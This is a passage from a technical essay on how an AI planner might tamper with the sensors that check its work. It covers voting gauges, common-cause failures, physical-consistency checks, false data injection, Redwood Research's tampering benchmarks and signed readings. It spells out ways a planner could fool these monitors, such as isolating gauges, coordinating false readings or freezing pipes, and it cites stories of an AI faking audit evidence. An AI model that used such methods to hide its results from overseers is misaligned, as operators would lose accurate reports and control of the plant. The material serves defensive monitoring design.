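In the first row, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean both states had given false observations, which the assumption rules out. In the second, the agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It can rule out just (1, 0), the only answer that would make both observations false. The third row shows why the theorem requires more than two observations when one state may be corrupt. Two are enough if they agree, since q + 1 matching observations must include a true one, but it takes three to guarantee that at least two match.

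In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has made every observation it needs, so the limit on learning time is very loose. For 10 states, 4 actions and an expected journey of at most 5 steps between any two states, the limit is about 21 billion steps. The theorem guarantees only that learning ends, though an agent that explored purposefully would need far fewer steps.

Theorem 19 is also stated in terms of corrupt states, whereas the median rule is stated in terms of false gauges. When all three isolation valves are closed, the plant is in one corrupt state but has three false gauges. The theorem applies to the gauges only if each one is treated as a separate viewpoint and at most q of them can be false. It also assumes that the quantity being measured stays the same while the agent collects its observations, but the pressure in a tank changes during that time.

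### Sensors that measure different things

Control engineers have studied a version of the problem in which the state changes over time and the sensors measure different parts of it. The tank's state might consist of the gas pressure and the liquid level. A mathematical model gives the next state from the present one and the known valve settings, and each sensor reports some combination of the state's components. An attacker can replace some sensors' readings with any values. In the noise-free case, the question is whether the system can still work out the state exactly.

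The answer depends on three numbers:

- p is the total number of sensors.
- k is the number of sensors under attack. The system knows this limit but not which sensors they are.
- θ is the smallest number such that any θ of the sensors, if honest, are enough to determine the state from their readings over a period of time.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, explain the answer by comparing sensor readings with an error-correcting code. Two different states can produce identical readings on at most θ − 1 sensors, since θ identical readings would fix the state. Honest readings from two different states therefore differ on at least p − θ + 1 sensors. The system can recover the state as long as the true state always explains more of the readings than any false one, which requires

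k < (p − θ + 1)/2.

A system that only needs to detect an attack can do so when up to p − θ sensors are false, because an attacker must falsify at least p − θ + 1 sensors to turn the readings of one state into those of another.

With p = 5 and θ = 2, the condition is k < 2, so the system can correct one attacked sensor and detect up to three. Mishra and colleagues show why it cannot correct two. Suppose two states would produce the same reading only on sensor 1, and that sensors 2 and 3 match the first state while sensors 4 and 5 match the second. Either the first state is true and an attacker has falsified sensors 4 and 5, or the second is true and the attacker has falsified sensors 2 and 3. Both explanations require two falsified sensors, so the readings give no reason to prefer either.

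The system can detect attacks on up to three sensors only if it does not also correct errors. An attacker who controls three sensors can make four of the five fit a false state. A system that corrects single errors would then discard the fifth, which is uncompromised, and return the false state. Such a system can reliably recognise an attack it cannot correct only if the attack involves at most two sensors.

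| p | θ | Attacked sensors it can correct | Attacked sensors it can detect without correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first row describes three gauges that measure the same pressure. An example for the second row is a tank with one gauge for the gas pressure at the top, one for the liquid level, and one for the pressure at the bottom, which equals the gas pressure plus the pressure from the weight of the liquid above it. At any instant, two of these readings determine the third. If the planner isolates the top gauge, the readings become inconsistent, but the system cannot identify which one is false. Three sensors that measure different quantities in this way therefore protect less against false readings than three that measure the same quantity, unless the readings over time reveal which sensor is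 wrong.

In the best case, θ = 1, each sensor could determine the state alone, and the condition becomes k < p/2, meaning that fewer than half the sensors are under attack. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, also derive this limit. They prove that the state can be uniquely determined with k sensors under attack if and only if the remaining sensors can still determine it after any 2k sensors are removed. If half the sensors are under attack, removing twice as many leaves none, so no method can guarantee the correct state when half or more are under attack. They note that earlier work had found the same limit.

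These results assume that the attacker can send any values at any time, but only from a fixed set of sensors. A planner could isolate A for a few minutes, reopen it and then isolate B. Only one gauge would be false at any moment, so the median would be safe, but a method that combines readings over an hour would include false readings from two of the three gauges. The limit on k therefore has to count every sensor attacked during the period the method covers.

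Noise makes the unattacked sensors harder to identify, because their readings no longer agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues run a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy readings with a model's predictions, on every possible group of p − k sensors. They accept a group if its readings differ from the filter's estimates by no more than noise would explain. This group may still include attacked sensors, but Mishra and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, its average squared error is almost certainly no worse than that of a filter on the least informative group of p − k unattacked sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, since the attacker could make the attacked sensors useless by having them always report zero.

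However, an average over a long period is a weak guarantee for a pressure limit, because an average squared error of 0.01 over 1,000 readings could come from a single error of about 3 bar and no error the rest of the time. The number of groups also grows quickly, from 5 with 5 sensors and 1 under attack to more than 10²³ with 1,000 sensors (as in LeCun's turbofan engine) and 10 under attack. Lee and colleagues reduce the computation by running one observer per sensor and comparing groups only afterwards, but there can still be many groups to compare.

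### A claim to go beyond half

In the preprint *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Liu (2025) claims that the limit of one half is too conservative. Liu argues that a noise-free linear system can recover its state even when half or more of its sensors are false, as long as any p − k of its p sensors are enough to determine the state. Liu first lists candidate states by ignoring each possible set of k attacked sensors in turn and computing the state from the others. One of these sets contains the sensors that were actually attacked, so the true state must be on the list.

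The true state is on the list, but, as Liu acknowledges, the list doesn't show which candidate it is, so the preprint adds two ways of choosing. The first ignores k + 1 sensors at a time, which makes the true state appear at least p − k times, and looks for a value that repeats. The second keeps only candidates that change from one time step to the next as the model predicts. In one simulation with six sensors, four of them under attack, the first method produced six candidates. Two were identical and correct, and the other four all differed. The second method found the right state even with five of the six sensors under attack.

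In these simulations, the false signals were large offsets and waves that bore no relation to one another, but a planner can easily make its false readings agree. If it isolates three of five gauges at 2 bar and then raises the tank to 9 bar, the candidates are 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, and the false value appears more often than the true one. The second method might detect that 2 bar does not fit a wide-open nitrogen valve. But if the model predicts only changes in pressure, the method would miss a planner that subtracted the same 5 bar from the calibration of three gauges, because the false pressure would rise and fall with the true one.

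Liu considers such coordination very hard because the attacker must know the system's equations, find false signals that satisfy them and apply those signals at the right times. That may be reasonable for an outsider, but a planner with a good world model already has much of this knowledge, and in the tank it only needs to close several valves at the same pressure.

The claim also cannot hold as a guarantee against every attack. If two gauges read 2 and 9 and one is under attack, the preprint's condition is met, because either gauge alone would determine the pressure. Yet no calculation on those two numbers can reveal which is true. The preprint's argument relies on the attacked set staying the same over time, but that set is still unknown, and different sets can explain the same readings. The preprint does give a condition that guarantees its first method will succeed, but that condition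 fails whenever half or more of the sensors are under attack, including in its own example with four of six. In those cases, recovery depends on the attacker failing to coordinate the false readings.

### When the gauges disagree

A voting system needs a rule for handling disagreements. If one of three gauges differs from the others, the system can continue with the median, but it should alert the operators and stop using that gauge. The remaining two can detect another false reading but not correct it. If they disagree, the safest response is to assume the higher pressure and close the nitrogen valve. Closing it unnecessarily loses some output, but mistaking 9 bar for 2 bar could destroy the tank.

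The designers could apply that caution from the beginning and always use the highest of the three readings. The planner would then have to falsify all three gauges to hide a high pressure. But a single gauge stuck high would stop the work. If each gauge sticks high once in ten years, these faults would stop the work about once every three years and four months, whereas the median would be wrong only if two gauges were stuck at the same time.

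The system needs a threshold for disagreement that is wide enough to allow for ordinary noise. Lee and colleagues assume that noise never exceeds a known limit and derive a threshold that uncorrupted sensors never exceed. For three gauges of the same pressure, each accurate to within 0.1 bar, the system raises an alarm if any gauge differs from the average of the three by more than √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17 bar. Small false readings can escape this check, but without an alarm the average is at most 0.27 bar from the true pressure, even if two of the three gauges have been corrupted. The planner could therefore run the tank at no more than about 4.27 bar without setting off the alarm, for a gain of at most 0.13.

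Real noise will sometimes exceed any threshold and cause a false alarm. If a false alarm closes both valves halfway through the 26 minutes and 40 seconds, 7 cubic metres are left at the end instead of 5. That loss of 2 is as large as the planner's gain from successful tampering. If the system checks the gauges every second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, it will stop about once every 12 days of continuous operation. A wider threshold would cause fewer false alarms but allow larger falsifications.

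If tampering leads to a stop, the lost output penalizes the planner, but the threat of a stop can also give it a reason to tamper. Suppose gauge C drifts upward by accident and is about to trigger a stop. The planner could avoid losing output by isolating C while it still agrees with the others. This requires tampering with only one gauge, even if the median could outvote several. The designers could leave output lost to a stop out of the planner's objective, but then a stop would no longer deter it from tampering.

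### The effect on the gain from tampering

Voting reduces G to zero, apart from small noise, for a planner that can corrupt at most q of 2q + 1 gauges, because the vote still shows the true pressure. This assumes that the planner loses nothing from an accidental stop. For a planner that can corrupt q + 1 gauges, G is again 2, as with one gauge, and only the effort is greater. The table assumes an effort of 0.5 for each valve and a penalty of 10, as before.

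| Gauges | Gauges the planner must falsify | Total effort | Tampering pays while the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.0 | never pays |

False alarms can weaken this deterrent. Suppose the three gauges would reveal the planner's tampering 15% of the time, which is enough to deter it. If frequent false alarms lead operators to dismiss half of the real ones, the effective rate falls to 7.5%, which is too low to deter the planner.

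The limit of q depends on the planner's reach, and a planner that gains access to one more valve can recover the whole gain at once. The planner may also be able to overwrite the result of the vote before it reaches the safety cost, in which case it has to falsify only one number, however many gauges there are. The number of gauges also doesn't matter if a single cause can make several of them fail together. If one command closes all the isolation valves, tampering with seven gauges takes an effort of 0.5 instead of 2.0, the same as with one gauge.

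## Diverse sensors and failures with a common cause

Engineers fit spare gauges because they expect each gauge to fail for its own reasons. But three gauges of the same model, on pipes of the same design, also share many possible causes of failure.

### What copies add

Suppose each of the tank's three pressure transmitters has a 0.01 probability of giving a false reading during a batch. If they fail independently, a two-of-three vote fails only when at least two transmitters fail in the same batch. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth of the probability for a single transmitter.

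The beta-factor model, a standard tool of reliability engineering, drops the assumption of independence. It divides each sensor's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from common-cause failures, which disable all the sensors at once, and the rest comes from independent failures. For three sensors and a two-of-three vote, the probability of failure is about

βp + 3((1 − β)p)².

If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.00024. The vote then fails with a probability of about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure. About four fifths of its failures come from common causes.

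| Gauges | Vote fails if all failures are independent | Vote fails if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.0010 |

Adding gauges cannot reduce the vote's probability of failure below βp. With three gauges, reducing β from 10% to 1% would lower that probability to about 0.0004, a much larger improvement than adding four more gauges would bring.

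The model is crude, since a real common cause may affect only two of the three gauges. It also ignores the direction of the errors, which matters for a median. If one gauge sticks low and another sticks high, the median still comes from the third. But a common cause tends to push the readings the same way, so the errors do not cancel.

### Programs that failed together

Having a separate team develop each instrument and its software might reduce β. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea on software in 1984 and published their full account, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and produced 241 yes-or-no results along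 the way. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed at once on two of those.

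Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Program 8 failed on 323 tests and program 20 on 936, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.3 tests. Instead, program 20 failed on all 323 tests that program 8 failed, although students at different universities wrote the two programs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute both mistakes to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. They suggest that some parts of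 a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing critics of describing their work inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that using several versions can still improve reliability, but perhaps by less than the assumption of independence predicts.

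In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures. The remaining shared failures are also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence where the required reliability is extremely high. A tester would need billions of runs to show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs.

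Cost used to confine N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models now write programs cheaply, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from the same language model may contain the same mistakes, so even twenty of them could have a high β.

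### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

Physical sensors can fail from the same cause even when designers mount them far apart. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. David and Sartorius, who took part in the investigation at the French accident agency BEA, describe it in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

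The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Three days before the flight, someone rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got inside and froze during the cruise. Two sensors, mounted symmetrically on either side of the fuselage, stopped at identical values. This disabled the automatic protections against a high angle of attack and made the cockpit display show the wrong speeds for those protections.

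David and Sartorius do not describe how the flight computers combined the three sensors, so their account does not confirm that the two frozen sensors outvoted the working one. But a median would have failed in the same way, because two of the three readings were false and agreed with each other. The stall warning sounded close to the correct angle, which indicated that the third sensor was still working.

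The ice was only one cause of the accident. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know that the sensors had frozen. They improvised a test of the protections at about 4,000 feet and waited for them to act. After the stall warning, the captain added thrust, the nose rose steeply, and he lost control. Still, the sensor failure shows why distance alone is a weak form of diversity. Placing sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage helps protect against losing them all to one bird strike, but not to a rinse of the whole aircraft.

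### From chance to choice

In the beta-factor model, a shared weakness matters in proportion to how often something triggers it. Programs 8 and 20 failed together about once in every 3,100 random tests, but anyone who knew the weakness and could choose the inputs could make both programs fail every time.

Similarly, a planner returns the plan with the best predicted score. If it compares 10,000 plans and only one corrupts most of the gauges, it will return that plan whenever that plan scores best, even though a plan drawn at random would almost certainly leave the vote intact.

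Suppose a plant might contain any of 50 shared weaknesses, each independently present with a probability of 2%. If a weakness is present, accidents trigger it in one batch out of 10,000. The expected number of accidental failures is then 50 × 0.02 × 0.0001 per batch, or one in 10,000 batches. But the probability that the plant has at least one weakness is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and this is the relevant figure for a planner that can gain by exploiting any of them.

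This reasoning applies only if the planner can reach the weakness, the world model can predict its effect, and the gain exceeds the effort and the expected penalty. A world model has few records from which to learn about rare weaknesses, but one with general knowledge of physics might predict them anyway, as an engineer can foresee a failure that has never happened at their plant.

Changes to the scene deserve particular attention because one change can affect many sensors. Suppose the gas in the tank is damp and the nitrogen arrives very cold. A long burst of nitrogen while the tank is at 2 bar might freeze the moisture in all three short pipes, trapping gas at that pressure against the transmitters. The planner could then raise the tank to 9 bar while every gauge still read 2 bar. Removing its access to the isolation valves would not help, because it would need only the nitrogen valve,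 which it must operate to do its job.

This plan takes almost no effort. With G at 2 and a penalty of 10, tampering has positive expected value if the predicted chance of detection is below about 0.17, compared with 0.083 for a planner that has to close two separate isolation valves. The burst would also look much like ordinary operation, which may keep the predicted chance of detection low.

### Four kinds of diversity

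Each kind of difference between redundant sensors removes some shared causes while leaving others.

| Difference | Example on the tank | Cause it can remove | Cause it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A strain gauge that measures how far the steel wall stretches | Frozen or closed pipes | A false number on a shared network |
| Place | A transmitter at the bottom of the tank | A blockage at the top | One calibration command sent to every transmitter |
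| Maker | Transmitters with different software | A fault in one maker's software | Frozen pipes |
| Data path | A separate cable to a separate computer | Overwritten numbers on one network | Frozen pipes |

A designer who buys three transmitters from three makers may overestimate how safe the system is, since one cold spell could still freeze all three transmitters' pipes. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove each one or make it less likely. To defend against a planner, designers must consider every common cause of failure the planner could bring about, even if it rarely occurs by accident.

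If sensors work on different physical principles, the planner may have to find a separate method for corrupting each one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) lists some methods that work on vehicles: fake satellite signals for GPS, sound for gyroscopes and electromagnetic interference for magnetometers. It isn't obvious that any of these would work on the other two kinds of sensor. If each method takes effort and carries its own risk of detection, a diverse set of sensors raises both c and d.

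Diversity also makes disagreements harder to interpret. Suppose a transmitter is accurate to within 0.1 bar, and a strain gauge, which also responds to the temperature of the wall, is accurate to within 0.5 bar. Their readings can differ by 0.6 bar when both are working, so the alarm threshold has to be at least that high. In the worst case, the strain gauge reads 0.5 bar too low, and a planner that controls the transmitter sets its reading 0.6 bar below the strain gauge's. The true pressure can then be 5.1 bar while the transmitter reads 4. The planner's gain is at most about 0.52, compared with 2 without the strain gauge. The strain gauge therefore removes most of the incentive to corrupt the transmitter, but the tank still exceeds its limit.

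### Readings tied together by physical laws

Sensors that measure different quantities can be used to check one another because physical laws connect those quantities. If the planner reports 4 bar while running at 9, the level gauge will show a loss of 2.25 cubic metres after ten minutes instead of the expected 1.5. A flow meter at the outlet would show at once that the flow was too high for the reported pressure. A thermometer and a meter on the nitrogen supply would add another check, because the amount, temperature and volume of the gas determine its pressure.

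Such checks work only when the plant is in a state where a false reading would conflict with another sensor's. With the outlet closed, the level stays constant at any pressure, so an operator can't use a level gauge to check a reading of 2 bar. With the outlet open, the volume of liquid falls by about 0.11 cubic metres a minute at 2 bar and 0.225 at 9 bar. An operator who doubts the pressure transmitter can therefore open the outlet briefly and watch the level.

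Andersson and Dán automate this kind of test. Their method uses alarms from a separate detector to update the probability that each sensor is under attack. If a sensor's probability is in an uncertain middle range, the method selects a safe control action that makes the predictions with and without that sensor differ as much as possible. It then stops using sensors it classifies as compromised. The method relies on the controlled system being nonlinear, meaning that the effect of an action varies with the state, as the effect of opening the outlet varies with the pressure. In simulated attacks on a device that balances a pole, it performed significantly better than the methods they compared it with, especially when the attack lasted a long time.

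Andersson and Dán assume, however, that the attacker cannot manipulate the control input. A planner that corrupts its own sensors also chooses the control input, so it could avoid every action that would expose a false reading. A separate controller would therefore have to run the tests. Andersson and Dán also treat attacks on different sensors as independent when they calculate the probabilities, which is wrong if the attacks have a common cause.

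The laws constrain a planner only as long as it leaves some of the connected readings alone. In *false data injection*, an attacker changes several readings together so that they still satisfy the equations that the system uses to check them. Let x be the state of the plant and y = Hx the readings, where the matrix H converts a state into the readings it would produce. The system estimates a state x̂ from the readings and computes the residual y − Hx̂, which is large when no state fits them well. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any false change of state c, the estimate moves to x̂ + c. The residual becomes

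(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. The check finds nothing because the false readings describe a state that could exist.

The tank described earlier has gauges for the gas pressure, the depth of the liquid and the pressure at the bottom. When the gas is at 9 bar and the liquid is 3 metres deep, the bottom gauge reads about 9.3 bar, since the liquid adds roughly 0.1 bar per metre. If the planner changed only the gas reading to 4 bar, the mismatch with the bottom gauge would expose it, but if it also changes the bottom reading to 4.3 bar, all three readings are consistent with gas at 4 bar. To pass a check that covers the whole time the tank is draining, it must also falsify the depth readings so that the liquid appears to fall at the slower rate expected at 4 bar.

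That last requirement can remove the gain. Suppose the system computes the task cost from the same depth reading. To be consistent with the false low pressure reading, the depth reading must show the tank draining as slowly as it would at 4 bar, with 5 cubic metres left at the end. The tampering plan then costs 5, the same as the honest plan, so G is zero.

This result depends on how accurate the model is and where the task cost comes from. If operators know the flow rate for a given pressure only to within 10%, the planner can show the liquid falling 10% faster than expected at 4 bar. The true pressure is then 4.84 bar, 4.6 cubic metres remain, and the gain is 0.4. If the task cost comes from a scale under the receiving tank, and the check does not use that scale, the planner regains the full gain of 2.

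### How much room a conservation law leaves

In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) measured how far a physical law limits such attacks. A digital twin is a computer model continually corrected by incoming readings. Theirs estimates how many people walk along each street in central Melbourne, using six years of hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters. The counters cover only 1.18% of the walkable street segments, which leaves an attacker a lot of freedom.

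The law is that people do not appear or vanish at a street junction, apart from those who use nearby entrances, stations and car parks. The twin's alarm score is the sum of how far the counts differ from the twin's prediction and how badly the estimated flows violate the law. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the twin completely, including its alarm threshold. The attacker adjusts the false counts step by step to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without setting off the alarm. The researchers ran the attack with and without the law, at the same rate of false alarms, and defined the attack margin as the share of the damage that the law prevents.

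With one counter under attack, the law cut the largest distortion found from 9.4% of pedestrian traffic to 4.3%, a margin of 0.54. With 20 counters under attack, about a third of the total, the law cut it only from 62.8% to around 51%, a margin of 0.19. An attacker with many counters can fake readings that nearly obey the law, just as a planner with access to every gauge can fake the readings of a tank draining slowly at 4 bar.

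Only the real street network gave this protection. When the researchers linked nearby streets by distance instead of by actual connections, the twin still detected simple attacks well, but the margin with five compromised counters fell from 0.39 to 0.09. An attacker can imitate nearby counters rising and falling together, but it is harder to fake readings that satisfy a law that also covers streets without counters.

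The law made the most difference against carefully designed attacks. With five compromised counters, replayed data went undetected for a median of 18 hours without the law and 15 with it. For attacks designed against the twin itself, the detector without the law usually raised no alarm within a week, while the detector with it took a median of 64 hours. Slow falsification remained difficult to detect even with the law. When the false counts drifted from the truth over 30 days, 26% of the attacks escaped detection for a week.

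The margins are estimates and could be too high, since a better search might find more damaging attacks that satisfy the law. The tank also has far more sensors for its size than Melbourne, so the percentages do not carry over. More importantly, the simulated attacker can only change data, while a planner can also alter the physical world. The planner could satisfy the law with true readings from a scene it has rearranged, much as someone could lower a pedestrian count by closing the street.

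The same study shows that strict checks can cause false alarms. When the researchers ran the twin on data from the start of the pandemic, when foot traffic fell to about a tenth of its normal level, it flagged 42% of the hours in the first month, although nobody had tampered with anything. In the first days, the sudden but real change looked like a coordinated attack. A plant that switched to a thinner liquid, which drains faster at the same pressure, could also get false alarms. If the operators then relax the check, the planner can tamper more without being detected.

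### Detecting false agreement

When all the readings agree and fit the laws of physics, a checker needs some other sign of tampering. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for one inside the model that predicts the readings. Their 2023 paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, introduces four text datasets in which several measurements of one outcome can all be false at once.

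In the simplest collection, short Python programs protect a diamond in a simulated vault or steal it. Three measurements check for an object as shiny as a diamond, for one as hard as a diamond, and for the word "Diamond" in the vault's description of its contents. In one example, a thief takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains in the vault, and altered code falsifies the other two measurements. All three measurements are therefore positive, even though they test different properties.

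Another collection contains stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions, so each measurement gets its data by a different route. In some stories the system plans to falsify all three measurements, for example with a fake website and invented records. Of the remaining two collections, one concerns properties of rewritten texts and the other concerns incorrect computer functions that pass their tests.

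Each collection has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes do not. A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn this model into a detector that separates real successes from false ones, without access to the truth about any untrusted example. Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would do so half the time.

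Their most successful method overall uses failed tampering. If two measurements show a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the language model's internal representation as input, to distinguish these inconsistent examples from the trusted ones. They then apply it to examples in which all the measurements agree. They hope that the language model represents successful and failed tampering in similar ways. In the tank, this would mean training the probe on cases where the gauges read 2, 2 and 9, then using it to judge cases where they read 2, 2 and 2.

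On the diamond examples, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best, though far from perfectly, and it also beat the baselines on the rewritten texts. On the computer functions, no method beat the simplest baselines, perhaps because the language model could not predict the test results well.

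These results show that false agreement sometimes leaves a detectable trace in a model of the readings. They do not settle the Alignment Research Center's earlier question of whether honest and false agreement can always be told apart. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no system in the experiments was trying to avoid detection. A planner's tampering could be harder to detect, because a planner chooses plans it predicts will succeed. The planner would leave inconsistent readings mainly when its world model was wrong, so a detector trained on failed attempts would have few examples to learn from.

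## Tamper-evident seals and signed readings

Redundant and diverse sensors expose tampering only when their readings conflict, so a planner that keeps every reading consistent can escape notice. Seals and digital signatures can reveal tampering even when the readings look plausible. A broken seal indicates that someone has opened the instrument, and an invalid signature indicates that a reading was altered or did not come from that instrument.

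### Evident, resistant and responsive hardware

Tamper-evident hardware only leaves a trace of interference, such as a torn label. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to get into, for example because it has a thick steel case. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and reacts, usually by erasing the secrets it holds.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, is the US government standard for devices that store cryptographic keys. It builds on an international standard that, according to NIST, defines four levels of security. The table gives the physical requirements for each level. The entries for levels 1 to 3 are based on a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), and the entry for level 4 is based on one by the hardware maker Utimaco (2021). Utimaco's summary seems to describe the previous version of the standard.

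| Level | Physical protection | Property it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, opaque covering | Evidence |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, circuits that react when someone opens a cover or door | Resistance and response |
| 4 | An envelope that detects and responds to tampering, protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme temperatures | Response on every side |

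Tampering with a level 2 device goes unnoticed until someone inspects it, whereas a level 3 device can react as soon as someone opens a cover. But DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 Levels Explained* claims only a high probability that the older standard's level 3 mechanisms will detect and respond to intruders. Level 4's environmental protection matters if a planner cannot touch the device but controls the heating or power supply around it.

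The standard covers the module that holds the keys. If the wires inside a pressure transmitter were connected to the wrong pressure element, a certified module would still sign the false readings. The enclosure therefore has to protect the pressure element and its wiring too.

### How a signed reading works

Suppose the designers replace the tank's transmitter with one that signs its readings using a private key that never leaves the housing. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A checking computer that the planner does not control decides whether to accept each reading.

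1. The checking computer sends the transmitter a random number that it has not used before.
2. The transmitter measures the pressure and combines its own identity, the reading and the random number into a message.
3. It condenses the message into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs the hash with its private key.
4. It sends the message and the signature over the plant's network.
5. The checking computer calculates the hash again from the message it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. It also checks that the message contains the right random number and arrived within, say, half a second.

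The signature identifies the source, because only this transmitter holds the private key. It also exposes any change made in transit, because changing a 9 to a 2 changes the hash, and the planner cannot sign the new hash. The random number shows that the reading is fresh. Without it, an old signed reading of 2 bar would still pass the check when the tank was at 9 bar.

The planner may still be able to block messages, so the designers have to treat missing readings as dangerous and make the nitrogen valve close if, for example, three in a row fail to arrive.

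All of this depends on handling the keys carefully. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of a monitor that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed for containers of nuclear material. The first is a battery-powered device with a loop of optical fibre. When someone opens the container, the seal breaks and the device sends the inspectors a signed, encrypted message.

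That version used the same key for signing and for checking. Staff had to load it into both the monitor and the inspectors' computer, and anyone who stole a copy could have forged messages. In the second version, the monitor generated its own private key and destroyed it if it detected tampering. However, the public key reached the inspectors over the site operator's network, so the operator could have substituted another. In the third version, a device the inspectors control signs the monitor's public key before installation, so that they can recognise a substitute. The fourth version generates fresh encryption keys automatically, so the inspectors do not have to manage them, and old messages stay secret even if someone later extracts the permanent key.

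Staff should therefore register the tank transmitter's public key before the planner has any access to the network. The Sandia monitor can also verify that commands come from the inspectors' system. A transmitter with the same feature would reject a false calibration command unless the planner had the key for signing commands.

### True readings of a false scene

A valid signature does not establish that conditions at the sensor match those it is meant to monitor. If the planner closes the isolation valve at 2 bar and then raises the tank pressure to 9 bar, the transmitter correctly measures 2 bar in the short pipe and signs that reading. The checking computer accepts the reading because it is fresh, unaltered and from the right instrument.

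| Tampering plan | Effect of a sealed transmitter that signs its readings | Does the plan still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number on the network | The signature no longer matches | No |
| Send an old reading again | The random number is wrong | No |
| Send a false calibration | The transmitter rejects the command | No |
| Close the isolation valve | None | Yes |
| Change the number after the signature check | None | Yes |

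The gain G stays at 2 as long as the planner can close the valve or change the number after the check. However, the signing transmitter blocks the small false calibration that a camera on the isolation valve did not deter.

The designers could also lock the isolation valve open with a seal that breaks when someone turns it. This would extend tamper evidence to one part of the scene, but it would not help against ice in the pipe or other ways of staging a false scene, which require sensors placed elsewhere.

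### Sensors on the territory of the state they monitor

Arms-control specialists have worked on sealed sensors and signed data for decades. A seismometer that monitors a ban on underground nuclear tests is most useful close to possible test sites, which are on the territory of the state under suspicion. This host state might falsify the data. It may also fear that the monitoring state will spy with the equipment or invent data to accuse it.

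*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a solution that Sandia developed over nearly two decades. It links two or more private authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. The host can read all the data at any time, and an outside arbiter can confirm that they are authentic. With a single shared key, the monitoring state could forge the record of an explosion, and an arbiter could not tell who had written it.

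Simmons calls this a complete technical solution, but he assumes that the parties already have a suitable system for acquiring the data. He considers only deception by forging, modifying or retransmitting the data. The scheme therefore secures the data path but does not show whether the ground around the seismometer is shaking for the reason it appears to be.

The host's position is much like the planner's. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, compare guarding a country's own nuclear material with inspecting another country's. The domestic defender owns the building, the material and the fences, and commands the staff, whereas in treaty monitoring the potential cheat controls all of these. They note that few other fields require the honest party to openly install its equipment on the adversary's walls. The host can also insist on understanding and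 approving the equipment, so inspectors cannot rely on keeping its design secret.

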